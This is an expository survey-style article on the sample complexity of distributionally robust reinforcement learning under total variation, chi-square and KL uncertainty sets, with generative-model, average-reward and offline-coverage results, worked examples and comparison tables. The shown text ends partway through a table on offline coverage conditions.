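# Learning robust policies from a generative model, an offline dataset or online interaction

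## Generative models: sampling any state and action on request

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from data how to act over a series of steps. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. At each step the agent takes an action a in its current state s, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves at random to a next state, with transition probabilities that depend on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. Some tasks run in episodes of H steps. Others have no fixed end, and each further step then multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

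A policy that does well in training may do badly after deployment if the transition probabilities have changed. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning therefore looks for a policy that does well even in the worst environment near the nominal one, which is the environment that supplies the training data. The learner can get those data from a generative model, from a fixed offline dataset or by running episodes online. How much data it needs, and whether any amount is enough, depends partly on which of these it has.

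A generative model lets a learner choose any state and action and receive one next state, drawn at random from the transition probabilities of the nominal (training) environment. The learner can sample any pair as often as it likes. In a task with a fixed horizon of H steps, it also chooses the step. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh first studied learning from a generative model in 1999. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an idealisation that removes the need to explore, so the only remaining question is how much data a good decision requires.

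In robust learning, the samples come from the nominal environment, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and only the criterion differs. The uncertainty set contains every environment within distance ρ of the nominal one. A policy's robust value is its expected return in its worst-case environment, the member of that set where it does worst. The goal is a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best achievable, and the sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find one.

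### The plug-in method

The standard method first estimates the environment, then plans. The learner draws N next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, for NSA samples in all. It sets the estimated probability P̂(s′|s,a) to the share of the N draws from (s,a) that landed in s′. For each pair, it then defines an uncertainty set containing every distribution over next states within distance ρ of P̂(·|s,a). The best understood distance is total variation (TV), the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Because each pair has its own set, the worst case at one pair does not restrict the worst case at another.

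Planning proceeds by robust value iteration. The learner starts with a value V(s) = 0 for every state and repeats two updates:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · min Σ P(s′)V(s′), with the minimum over all P in the set around P̂(·|s,a)

V(s) ← the largest Q(s,a) over the actions a

The final policy takes the action with the largest Q in each state. Panaganti and Kalathil call this procedure robust empirical value iteration in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2022), and Shi, Li and colleagues call it distributionally robust value iteration in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the ordinary plug-in method, which takes a plain average under P̂ instead of the minimum. Because ρ is used only in planning,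 the same samples work for ordinary planning and for any radius.

Each round of updates shrinks the remaining planning error by a factor of γ, so after t rounds the error is at most γᵗ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the error is less than 0.0003 after a hundred rounds. These rounds require computation but no additional data.

The minimum looks expensive, because it ranges over all distributions on S states. For TV it reduces to a search over a single number α:

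min Σ P(s′)V(s′) = max over α of { Σ P̂(s′)·min(V(s′), α) − ρ(α − V_min) }

Here V_min is the lowest value of any state. The worst distribution moves probability ρ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state, and α is the value of the lowest-valued state it takes probability from. For example, if a state-action pair's next states are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 and occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average value is 0.68. With ρ = 0.3, the worst distribution moves 0.3 of probability from the best state to the worst, and the average falls to 0.38. With ρ = 0.6, it moves all 0.5 from the best state and another 0.1 from the middle one, so the average falls to 0.12 and α equals 0.6.

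The least valuable state may be one that the nominal environment never enters from (s,a), because TV distance allows probability to move onto any state, including states that no training episode would visit.

### Why equal sampling controls the error everywhere

That freedom would be a serious problem if some states had no data, but equal sampling prevents this. For a given value function V, the formula above gives the same penalty ρ(α − V_min) in the minimum around the true distribution and the minimum around the estimated one. The penalty cancels when the two are compared, leaving the gap between two ordinary averages of a clipped value function. With N independent draws, that gap is about the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by √N. Requiring it to be small at all SA pairs at once adds only a logarithmic factor.

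One-step errors then accumulate over time. Shi and colleagues bound the error in a policy's robust value by a discounted sum of one-step errors, with weights that depend on how often a worst-case environment visits each state. The weights are unknown but always add up to 1/(1−γ), so if every one-step error is below η, the accumulated error is below η/(1−γ), whichever states the agent visits in the worst-case environment. Every state has N samples, even if the nominal environment rarely or never reaches it, so the worst-case environment cannot lead to a state without data. The resulting guarantee holds from every starting state.

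### From S² to a matching bound

With a generative model, ordinary (non-robust) learning needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples to find a policy within ε of the best one, and that many suffice, up to logarithmic factors. For several years nobody knew whether robust learning under TV needs more samples or fewer.

In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022, first released in 2021) proved that about S²A/(ρ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) samples suffice. This bound grows without limit as ρ shrinks to zero, even though the robust problem then becomes the ordinary one. They also proved a lower bound that falls as ρ grows, and concluded that robust learning can need fewer samples than ordinary learning when the uncertainty set is large. That turned out to be right for TV, but their bounds did not establish it, because a falling lower bound only allows for a smaller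 sample requirement, and their upper bound was still far above what ordinary learning requires.

Panaganti and Kalathil, working at the same time, obtained a bound of S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²), with no dependence on ρ. They traced the extra factors of S and 1/(1−γ) to one step of their proof and left open whether the problem itself requires them. The learner computes its value function from the same samples it uses to estimate the transitions, so the two are not independent and the usual bounds for averages do not apply directly. They therefore proved a bound that holds for every possible value function at once, by covering the space of such functions with a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in S, and its logarithm adds a factor of S to the sample count.

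*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) first removed the factor S, in the finite-horizon setting. The method draws fresh samples for each of the H steps and plans backwards from the last. The value function for step h+1 is therefore independent of the samples for step h, so the proof can treat it as fixed and use a grid over the single number α instead of one over S dimensions. The resulting bound is SAH⁵/ε², compared with SAH⁴/ε² for ordinary learning in the same setting. In tests on the gambler's problem, a textbook task in which a player stakes money on coin flips, the learned policies still performed well when the task's parameters changed.

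*Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist, 2023) removes the extra factor of S for discounted problems. Its sample bounds are SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) at any radius and SA/((1−γ)³ε²) when the radius is below roughly (1−γ)/2. The small-radius bound was the first to match the requirement for ordinary, non-robust problems. The guarantee holds for any planning algorithm that solves the estimated problem accurately enough. Part of the proof uses an auxiliary problem in which a chosen state always leads back to itself. The values in this problem are independent of the samples from that state, so the proof does not need a grid over all value functions.

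Shi and colleagues then settled the question for TV. They proved that the plug-in method succeeds with about

SA/((1−γ)²ε²) · min{1/(1−γ), 1/ρ}

samples, and that with fewer than a constant fraction of this number, spread equally over the pairs, every method fails on some environment with probability at least 1/8. The two results agree up to logarithms for small enough ε, and for every radius that stays a fixed distance below 1. The table sets the history side by side, with constants and logarithms dropped. Its last column evaluates each bound for 100 states, γ = 0.9 (or H = 10) and ρ = 0.5, as a multiple of A/ε².

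| Result | Sufficient number of samples | Multiple of A/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | S²A/(ρ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) | 400,000,000 |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 100,000,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | SAH⁵/ε² (finite horizon) | 10,000,000 |
| Clavier and colleagues, any radius | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary learning, discounted | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 100,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | SA/((1−γ)² max{1−γ, ρ} ε²) | 20,000 |

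At this radius, every bound before Shi and colleagues' is higher than the ordinary requirement. Nearly all the improvement came from better proofs, since the algorithm hardly changed between the first row and the last.

### Why a larger radius makes learning cheaper

The saving comes from a limit on how much the robust values of different states can differ. Fix a policy, and write M for the highest robust value of any state and m for the lowest. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so M is at most 1 plus γ times a worst-case average over next states. One option always open to the worst case is to take probability ρ from wherever it lies and place it on the lowest state. The remaining 1−ρ is worth at most M, so the worst-case average is at most (1−ρ)M + ρm. Therefore

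M ≤ 1 + γ(1−ρ)M + γρm

and, after collecting the terms in M,

M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γρ).

When ρ is well above 1−γ, the right-hand side is about 1/ρ, whereas the corresponding limit in an ordinary problem is 1/(1−γ). The transfer acts like a restart because, at every step, the agent lands in the worst state with probability ρ, whatever it did before. The advantage of being in a good state therefore lasts about 1/ρ steps.

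A smaller spread means less noisy estimates. The crudest way to count samples assumes that the next state's value is as variable as it can be at every step, with a standard deviation of 1/(1−γ), and adds up the resulting errors over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. This gives N of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). Chen and colleagues show, for the ordinary problem of evaluating a fixed policy, that the crude count is too high by a factor 1/(1−γ), because values cannot swing that widely at every step of the same trajectory. Most terms in the discounted sum of variances cancel, and the total is of order 1/(1−γ)² where the crude argument has 1/(1−γ)³. Shi and colleagues sharpen this further. They bound the same sum by a constant times the spread divided by 1−γ, which makes the number of draws per pair

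N ≈ spread/((1−γ)²ε²).

A spread of 1/(1−γ) returns the ordinary rate, and a spread of 1/ρ gives the robust one.

The lower bound uses two small environments. State 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step, and in the nominal environment the agent never leaves it. State 0 gives no reward. From state 0, one action leads to state 1 with probability p and the other with the slightly smaller probability p − Δ, and the two environments differ only in which action is better. The worst case subtracts ρ from both probabilities, so p must exceed ρ for the choice to matter, and Shi and colleagues set it a little above max{1−γ, ρ}. A wrong choice then reduces the value by more than ε once Δ is of order (1−γ)·max{1−γ, ρ}·ε. Distinguishing success probabilities p and p − Δ takes about p/Δ² draws, and substituting the expressions for p and Δ gives 1/((1−γ)² max{1−γ, ρ} ε²) draws, which matches the upper bound.

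The factor SA appears in this lower bound because the theorem assumes N samples from every state-action pair. Only two actions in a single state are in doubt, so on these two environments a learner that knew which state and actions these were could use far fewer samples. The construction therefore gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed per pair when all pairs are sampled equally.

### A worked example, and what the saving is worth

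With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and an uncertainty radius ρ = 0.5, the horizon factor is 1/(0.1² × 0.5) = 200 for robust learning and 1/0.1³ = 1000 for ordinary learning. With 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.5, robust learning needs on the order of 400,000 samples and ordinary learning 2,000,000. The ratio between them is ρ/(1−γ), which is 5 here and grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.99 and the same radius, the horizon factors are 20,000 and 1,000,000. When ρ is below 1−γ, robust learning needs about as many samples as ordinary learning. For example, with ρ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, both horizon factors are 1000.

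These figures compare growth rates and don't show how many samples to budget for. The proof of the upper bound leaves a constant of 1,508 in front of the error, which is unlikely to be tight. Because the sample count depends on the square of the error, this constant alone multiplies the count by more than two million.

Although the robust policy takes fewer samples to find, in the nominal environment it can do no better than the ordinary optimum and often does worse. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a state worth 0, while a second action always leads to a state worth 0.6. In the nominal environment the first action is better, by 0.7 to 0.6. With ρ = 0.5, the worst case for each action moves probability 0.5 from the better state to the state worth 0, which leaves 0.2 for the first action and 0.3 for the second. The robust policy therefore picks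 the second and gives up 0.1 whenever the deployment environment matches the nominal one. The protection it gives in other environments can matter a great deal, since Panaganti and Kalathil prove that the worst-case performance of a non-robust policy can be as bad as that of a random one.

A large radius reduces the need for data because it makes the nominal transitions matter less. In the extreme case, ρ = 1, the uncertainty set contains every distribution, whatever the nominal one is, and the worst case always moves the agent to the lowest-value state. The best policy therefore takes the action with the largest immediate reward. The learner already knows the rewards, so it needs no transition data.

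Part of the reduction in samples also comes from measuring accuracy in absolute terms. In the example, ordinary values can differ between states by as much as 10, whereas robust values differ by at most about 1.8, so an error of 0.5 is much larger relative to the robust spread. If the target error is instead a tenth of the largest possible spread, ε becomes 1 for ordinary learning and about 0.18 for robust learning. The horizon factor divided by ε² is then 1000 in the ordinary problem and roughly 6,000 in the robust one, so the comparison reverses. The theorem of Shi and colleagues is correct as stated, but robust learning is "easier to learn" only for a fixed ε, not when ε is a fixed fraction of the largest possible spread.

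Even for a fixed ε, how much data robust learning saves over ordinary learning depends on the distance used to define the uncertainty set. The amount of data needed scales differently for Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-square sets, and with chi-square sets robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning.

### What the assumption leaves out

Clavier and colleagues argue that the generative model suits robust learning especially well, because an engineer who trains a controller in simulation already has the simulator, and the real machine is the unknown environment that the uncertainty set is supposed to cover. Chen and colleagues also cite simulators for driving, robotics and games. The argument is fair where it applies, but a simulator alone is not enough to justify it.

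Many simulators only run episodes. They start from an initial state, accept one action after another, and reset when the episode ends. A generative model must also let the user load any state and sample from it, thousands of times if necessary. This is trivial for a small game or an inventory model. It is harder for a physics engine whose state includes contact forces and a controller's internal variables, and impossible for a physical robot or a hospital ward, because nobody can put those systems into any chosen state.

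Being able to sample any state matters most when some states are hard to reach, as in a corridor of 20 rooms where one of two actions leads to the next room and the other returns the agent to the first. With a generative model, the learner can request the twentieth room as easily as the first. With an episodic simulator, a learner that acts at random gets through all 20 rooms about once in a million attempts. A learner that keeps track of which action worked in each room does far better, but it needs an exploration strategy, and the samples it uses to explore count toward the sample complexity of online learning. The bound of Shi and colleagues includes no such samples because a generative model makes exploration unnecessary. A simulator that can save and restore its state is an intermediate case. It allows repeated sampling from any state the learner has already reached, but the learner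 must still explore to reach new ones.

Equal sampling also requires the learner to sample every state-action pair, whether or not the pair matters. A warehouse robot whose state consists of six quantities with ten levels each has a million states. With ten actions and 1,000 draws per pair, the method needs ten billion samples, even if every sensible policy stays within a few thousand states. In ordinary learning, one could hope to ignore most of the other states. This is riskier under TV, because V_min appears in the update of every pair, so an error in the value of the lowest-value state spreads to all the others. That state may well be one that a good policy would never enter in training.

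An episodic learner may be unable to obtain that value. If the agent never reaches a state in the nominal environment, no number of episodes yields a sample from it, but the TV worst case can still send the agent there with probability ρ at every step. The online algorithm OPROVI-TV reaches a rate similar to that of Shi and colleagues, but only under an added assumption about the lowest value.

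## How sample counts differ between total variation, chi-square and KL sets

Robust learning with a total variation (TV) uncertainty set needs no more samples than ordinary learning, and often fewer. This result depends on how TV measures distance. With a chi-square or Kullback–Leibler (KL) set, robust learning can need many times more samples than ordinary learning, even with the same generative model and plug-in method.

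Write P⁰ for the nominal distribution over next states at one state-action pair, and P for another distribution. The two distances are

χ²(P‖P⁰) = Σ (P(s′) − P⁰(s′))² / P⁰(s′)

KL(P‖P⁰) = Σ P(s′) log( P(s′)/P⁰(s′) )

Chi-square and KL both compare P with P⁰ state by state, relative to the nominal probability. If P⁰(s′) is zero, giving s′ any probability makes the distance infinite, so these sets contain only transitions that can happen in the nominal environment, and a deterministic transition cannot change. In a TV set, the worst case can move a share ρ of any transition's probability, even a deterministic one's, to any state.

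The same radius also allows different amounts of change in the three sets. In the earlier example of next states worth 1, 0.6 and 0, a radius of 0.3 can lower the average from 0.68 to 0.38 under TV, 0.47 under chi-square and 0.36 under KL.

### Chi-square sets

For chi-square sets of any radius, Shi and colleagues proved that the plug-in method succeeds with about

SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + max{√ρ, ρ}/(1−γ))

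samples. They also proved that, with samples spread equally over the pairs, every method fails on some environment with probability at least 1/8 if the total is below a constant fraction of

SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + ρ/(1−γ)).

Chen and colleagues give the bounds in this form and credit them to the 2023 paper and its 2026 journal version. An earlier version of the paper had a weaker upper bound, SA(1+ρ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which is still 1/(1−γ) times the ordinary requirement as ρ approaches zero.

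Up to logarithms, the upper and lower bounds agree when ρ is below about (1−γ)² or above about 1. In between, they differ by at most a factor of order 1/√(1−γ), which is about 3 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. The lower bound is always at least the ordinary rate, and when ρ is above 1−γ it exceeds that rate by a factor of about ρ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a chi-square set of radius 1 requires about 100 times as many samples as ordinary learning, while a TV set of radius 0.5 requires about a fiftieth as many as ordinary learning.

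The reason lies in the one-dimensional form of the minimum:

min Σ P(s′)V(s′) = max over α of { Σ P̂(s′)·min(V(s′), α) − √(ρ · Var(min(V, α))) }

The chi-square penalty is √ρ times a standard deviation under P̂. Unlike the TV penalty, it does not cancel out of the estimation error. The learner has to estimate it from the same samples as the average, and the square root magnifies errors in the estimated variance.

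If a transition leads to failure with a small nominal probability p and otherwise to success, the worst case in the chi-square set raises the failure probability to p + √(ρp(1−p)). With ρ = 1 and p = 0.01, that is 0.11. If the learner instead estimates p as 0.02 from its samples, it computes 0.16, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate becomes an error of 0.05 in the worst-case probability, whereas under TV it would remain 0.01.

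With N draws, the error in the estimate of the failure probability p is about √(p/N). When p is near zero, the square root in the worst-case probability over a chi-square set of radius ρ multiplies this error by roughly ½√(ρ/p). The resulting error is about ½√(ρ/N), which doesn't depend on p. So a learner with a chi-square set doesn't get the smaller error that an ordinary learner gets when failures are rare.

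A rough calculation recovers the extra term in the lower bound. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it fails and 0 afterwards. Its value is most sensitive to the data when the worst-case failure probability is around 1−γ, which happens when the nominal probability is about (1−γ)²/ρ. An error η in the worst-case probability then changes the value by order η/(1−γ)². Setting η = ½√(ρ/N) and requiring a change below ε gives N of order ρ/((1−γ)⁴ε²). When ρ is below 1−γ, the nominal failure probability is close to 1−γ, so ordinary sampling error dominates and N follows the ordinary rate.

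In this example the values of the two states differ by order 1/(1−γ), as they can in an ordinary problem. A TV set with a large radius rules out such a gap, but a chi-square set barely changes the probability of a nearly certain transition, so the process can stay in a good state for a long time. So measuring ε relative to the spread of values, which reversed the comparison for TV, does not remove the need for extra samples here.

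The bound grows without limit in ρ because the hardest environment has rarer failures as ρ increases. In any fixed environment, the growth stops once ρ reaches 1/p_min − 1, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. A distribution that puts all its probability on a next state of nominal probability p is at chi-square distance 1/p − 1. At the threshold, the set therefore contains every distribution over the possible next states, and increasing ρ further does not enlarge it.

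### KL sets and the rarest transition

Under KL, p_min appears in the sample bounds themselves. The minimum again reduces to a search over one number:

min Σ P(s′)V(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log Σ P̂(s′)e^(−V(s′)/λ) − λρ }

In a KL set, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to e^(−V(s′)/λ), which shifts probability towards low-value states. With ρ = 0.5, a failure probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.22 in a KL set, compared with 0.08 in a chi-square set. A failure probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.13 in a KL set, more than a hundred times its nominal value, compared with 0.02 in a chi-square set.

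The learner is then relying heavily on an outcome it has seldom seen. The chi-square error above did not depend on p, but the KL error grows as p shrinks. For very rare outcomes, the number of draws has to rise almost in proportion to 1/p. The N draws can also miss the rare state entirely, in which case the estimate gives that state probability zero and the KL set around the estimate excludes it at every radius. With p = 0.01 and 100 draws, this happens 37% of the time.

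Early KL bounds did not depend on p_min but contained a factor e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Later work replaced the exponential with powers of 1/p_min. Li, Wang and Si's *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the best of these bounds, SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²), for sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget. This bound still does not return to the ordinary rate as ρ goes to zero.

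Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, obtain that return and give lower bounds for every radius. For ρ up to 1, the plug-in method succeeds with about

SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · ( min{e^(2ρ/p_min), 1 + 2√ρ/p_min, 2/p_min} + √ρ/(1−γ) )

samples. For ρ between 1 and log(1/p_min), the bracket becomes 1/p_min + e^ρ/(1−γ). The lower bound for ρ between 1−γ and log(1/p_min) has the same factor in front, multiplied by

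max{ 1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p_min }.

Below 1−γ, the lower bound is an existing one that equals the ordinary rate. The table shows the simplest case, where no transition is very rare (p_min is at least 1−γ), and omits constants and logarithms.

| Radius | Sufficient | Necessary | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ ≤ (1−γ)² | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | none |
| (1−γ)² to 1−γ | SA√ρ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | √ρ/(1−γ) |
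| 1−γ to 1 | SA√ρ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | SAρ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 1/√ρ |
| 1 to log(1/p_min) | SAe^ρ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | SAe^ρ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | none |
| log(1/p_min) and above | SA/p_min | SA/p_min | none |

Up to ρ = 1, these rates match the chi-square rates. Beyond 1, the sample count grows exponentially in ρ for KL sets and linearly for chi-square sets, but much of that difference comes from how the two divergences scale the radius. Putting all the probability on a next state of nominal probability p takes a KL radius of log(1/p) and a chi-square radius of 1/p − 1, so e^ρ on the KL scale corresponds to 1 + ρ on the chi-square scale.

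For general p_min, learning with a KL set needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors, when the radius ρ is below both (1−γ)² and p_min. A set this small can still offer some protection. With γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.01, the limit is ρ = 0.01, and a KL set of that radius allows a failure probability of 0.01 to rise to 0.027.

At intermediate radii, the largest gap between the bounds is a factor of about 1/√(1−γ) when p_min is at least 1−γ. The gap is much wider when transitions are rarer. Just below ρ = 1−γ, the sufficient number of samples is about √ρ/p_min times the necessary number, or roughly 300 times for γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.001. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues put the largest gap at max{1/(1−γ), (1−γ)/p_min}, which is 100 in this example, but their bounds for the individual ranges of ρ allow a larger one. It is not known which bound is loose, so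 it remains uncertain how many samples are needed when transitions are very rare and the radius is moderate.

**Above log(1/p_min).** At these radii the set allows the worst case to choose any possible next state with certainty. The update becomes

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · (the lowest V(s′) among next states with P⁰(s′|s,a) > 0)

and the learner is looking for the policy whose worst possible path is best. The transition probabilities no longer matter. The learner needs only a list of the next states that can occur, and it has to sample each pair until every one of them has turned up. Suppose there are 500 state-action pairs and each has a single next state of probability 0.01, with the others common. About 920 draws per pair, or 460,000 in all, then find every rare state with probability 95%. Wang and colleagues take the matching rate SA/p_min from earlier work on worst-path reinforcement learning.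 It does not depend on ε, since a complete list gives the exact answer.

The number of samples needed therefore drops abruptly at the threshold. Just below it, the lower bound is around SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²), and just above it the requirement is SA/p_min. A small example shows why. An agent receives no reward in its current state, and on each step it has a probability of 0.5 of moving to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. With γ = 0.9 and a KL set of radius 0.37, the worst-case probability of moving is 0.1, which gives the current state a robust value of 4.7. If the learner estimates the nominal probability as 0.48 instead of 0.5, its estimate of the robust value falls by 0.38, whereas the same error would change the ordinary value by only 0.06. At radius log 2, or about 0.69, the agent never moves in the worst case, so the robust value is zero and the learner doesn't need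 a precise estimate of the probability. Learning is hardest at radii where the worst case almost rules out the move to the rewarding state.

### The three sets side by side

The next table gives each bound as a multiple of SA/ε² for γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and p_min = 0.01, again with unknown constants dropped. The last column shows how far each set can raise the probability of a bad next state from its nominal value of 0.01.

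| Uncertainty set | Necessary | Sufficient | Worst-case probability of the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| TV | 200 | 200 | 0.51 |
| Chi-square | 6,000 | 8,100 | 0.08 |
| KL | 8,200 | 150,000 | 0.22 |

With 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.5, one unit in the table is 2,000 samples. Compared with the 400,000 samples found earlier for TV, chi-square takes 12 to 16 million and KL takes 16 to 300 million. The lower bounds formally hold only for small ε (below about 0.003 for KL at this γ), but all the entries scale as 1/ε², so their ratios do not change. The wide range for KL comes mostly from p_min. If the rarest transition had probability 0.1, the sufficient number of units would fall from 150,000 to about 22,000, while the necessary number would stay at 8,200.

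At equal radii the sets allow very different changes, as the last column shows, so the table is not evidence that TV gives the same protection for less data. To let the probability of the table's bad state rise to 0.51, as TV does at radius 0.5, a chi-square set needs radius 25 and a KL set needs radius 1.7. At those radii the chi-square requirement is about 250,000 units, and the KL requirement is between 87,000 and 153,000. But these radii match TV only for that transition. For a transition that goes either way with probability 0.5, a chi-square radius of 1 or a KL radius of 0.69 matches TV at 0.5. For a transition with a certain outcome, chi-square and KL sets allow no change at any radius.

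The choice of set therefore has to depend on the kind of error an engineer expects in the nominal environment. If the training simulator has the right outcomes with the wrong frequencies, a chi-square or KL set describes the problem well, and the extra samples it requires improve accuracy about rare outcomes. If the real system may do things the simulator never does, only a TV set covers them. With a generative model, the TV set also needs the fewest samples. In 2025, Chi and colleagues described tight bounds for broad families of uncertainty sets as an open problem, which the KL results only partly settle.

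### Average reward: what replaces the horizon

All the bounds above contain the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Some tasks run indefinitely with no reason to discount the future, so the natural goal is to maximize average reward per step. For these tasks, the span of the optimal bias function replaces the effective horizon. The bias of a state is the total extra reward an agent collects by starting there, before its reward settles to the long-run average, and the span is the largest difference in bias between two states.

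For TV sets, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, prove matching upper and lower bounds. Let H₀ be the span in the nominal problem and H_ρ the span in the robust one. Up to logarithms, the required number of samples is

SA/ε² · min{H₀, H_ρ} when ε is above about ρH₀,

SA/ε² · (min{H₀, H_ρ} + ρH_ρ²) when ε is below it.

The dividing line arises because the best robust average is at most ρH₀ below the best nominal average, so a learner that tolerates a larger error can solve the nominal problem instead. With ρ = 0.01 and H₀ = 10, this applies to any error tolerance above roughly 0.1.

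The extra term ρH_ρ², which seems to contradict the saving found for TV in discounted problems, arises because these sets may have a different radius at each state-action pair, with ρ as the maximum. If every pair has the same radius, the argument that limited the discounted spread to 1/(1−γ+γρ) limits H_ρ to 1/ρ. Then ρH_ρ² is at most H_ρ, and the total is at most of order H_ρ. When some pairs have a smaller radius, the agent can stay in a good state for a long time, as it can under chi-square, and robustness can again require extra samples.

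Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study sets defined by KL, TV, Wasserstein distance (which accounts for how far apart states are) and a family of divergences that includes chi-square. They assume only a weak condition on which states the agent can travel between, but for KL and the chi-square family the radius must also be small enough to keep every nominal transition possible. Their method needs about SA·H_ρ²/(p_min ε²) samples to estimate the best robust average reward and about SA·H_ρ²/(p_min² ε²) to find a near-optimal policy. For TV, the dependence on p_min may come from treating all the sets in one proof, since Yang, Chen and Chi avoid it under a stronger condition on the environment. Both papers assume a generative model.

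## Offline datasets: which states the data must cover

A learner with a generative model chooses which state-action pairs to sample, whereas a learner with an offline dataset has only records of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatments or a fleet's routes. The policy that chose the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy, and the learner often doesn't know it. In the standard model, the dataset holds N transitions (s, a, s′). Each pair (s, a) is drawn from a distribution d_b, which reflects how often the behaviour policy visits that pair, and s′ is drawn from the nominal transition probabilities. A pair therefore appears about N·d_b(s, a) times, which can range from zero to thousands.

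### Coverage in ordinary offline learning

Uneven counts can make the plug-in method fail even when the environment never changes. Chen and colleagues show this with two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 on average and the second 0, both with noise of variance 1, and the data contain N−1 pulls of the first arm and one pull of the second. A learner that picks the arm with the higher average chooses the wrong one whenever the single reading from the second arm exceeds roughly 1, which happens about 16% of the time. Increasing N doesn't fix this, because the second arm still has only one pull.

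The remedy is for the learner to be pessimistic and subtract a penalty of √(2 log(4A/δ)/n) from each arm's average, where A is the number of arms, n is the number of times that arm was pulled and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 pulls of the first arm, one of the second and δ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.1 and 3.2. The learner now picks the second arm only if its single reading exceeds about 4.1, which has a probability of two in 100,000. The learner needs about 1/(qε²) samples to reach accuracy ε, where q is the best arm's share of the data. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of other arms.

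In a task with many states, the share of data has to match the share of time that a good policy spends in each place. Write d*(s,a) for the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends at (s,a) in the nominal environment. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, set out the two standard coverage coefficients:

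C* = max over (s,a) of d*(s,a) / d_b(s,a)

C_clip = max over (s,a) of min{d*(s,a), 1/S} / d_b(s,a)

Pessimistic value iteration finds an ε-optimal policy from about S·C_clip/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions, and no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. If C* is infinite, the optimal policy uses a state-action pair that the data never contain. According to earlier work described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can then guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy.

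Clipping at 1/S looks arbitrary, but a short calculation explains it. Leaving out horizon factors, the learner's loss is at most of order

Σ over s of d*(s) / √(N·d_b(s, π*(s))),

since each state contributes its estimation error, weighted by how often the optimal policy is there. If the unclipped ratio is at most C*, each term is at most √(C*·d*(s)/N), and the S terms together come to at most √(S·C*/N). Now take 100 states, one of which has half of the optimal policy's time and 1% of the data. The unclipped ratio there is 50, so the bound allows a loss of 71/√N. The state's actual term is only 5/√N. One state with an average share of the data does little harm, however popular it is, because there can't be many such states. Its clipped ratio is 1. Replacing C* by C_clip in the bound costs at most a factor of two in the loss, and here it saves a factor of 50 in the coefficient. Clipping doesn't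 change the ratio of a state that the optimal policy visits less than 1/S of the time, and it can't rescue a pair with no data.

### Coverage across the uncertainty set

A robust policy must do well in environments where it visits different states than in the nominal one. Let d*_P(s,a) be the fraction of time the optimal robust policy spends at (s,a) under transition probabilities P. The data come from the nominal environment, but they must cover d*_P for every P in the uncertainty set.

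Early work required full coverage, meaning either that every state-action pair had some minimum share of the data or that the data covered whatever any policy might visit. Two later papers require much less. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, extend the clipped coefficient to the uncertainty set. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a squared ratio averaged over the data, which they call the robust partial coverage coefficient.

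| Condition | What must be finite, or positive | Policies to cover | Environments to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | min over (s,a) of d_b(s,a), positive | all | all |
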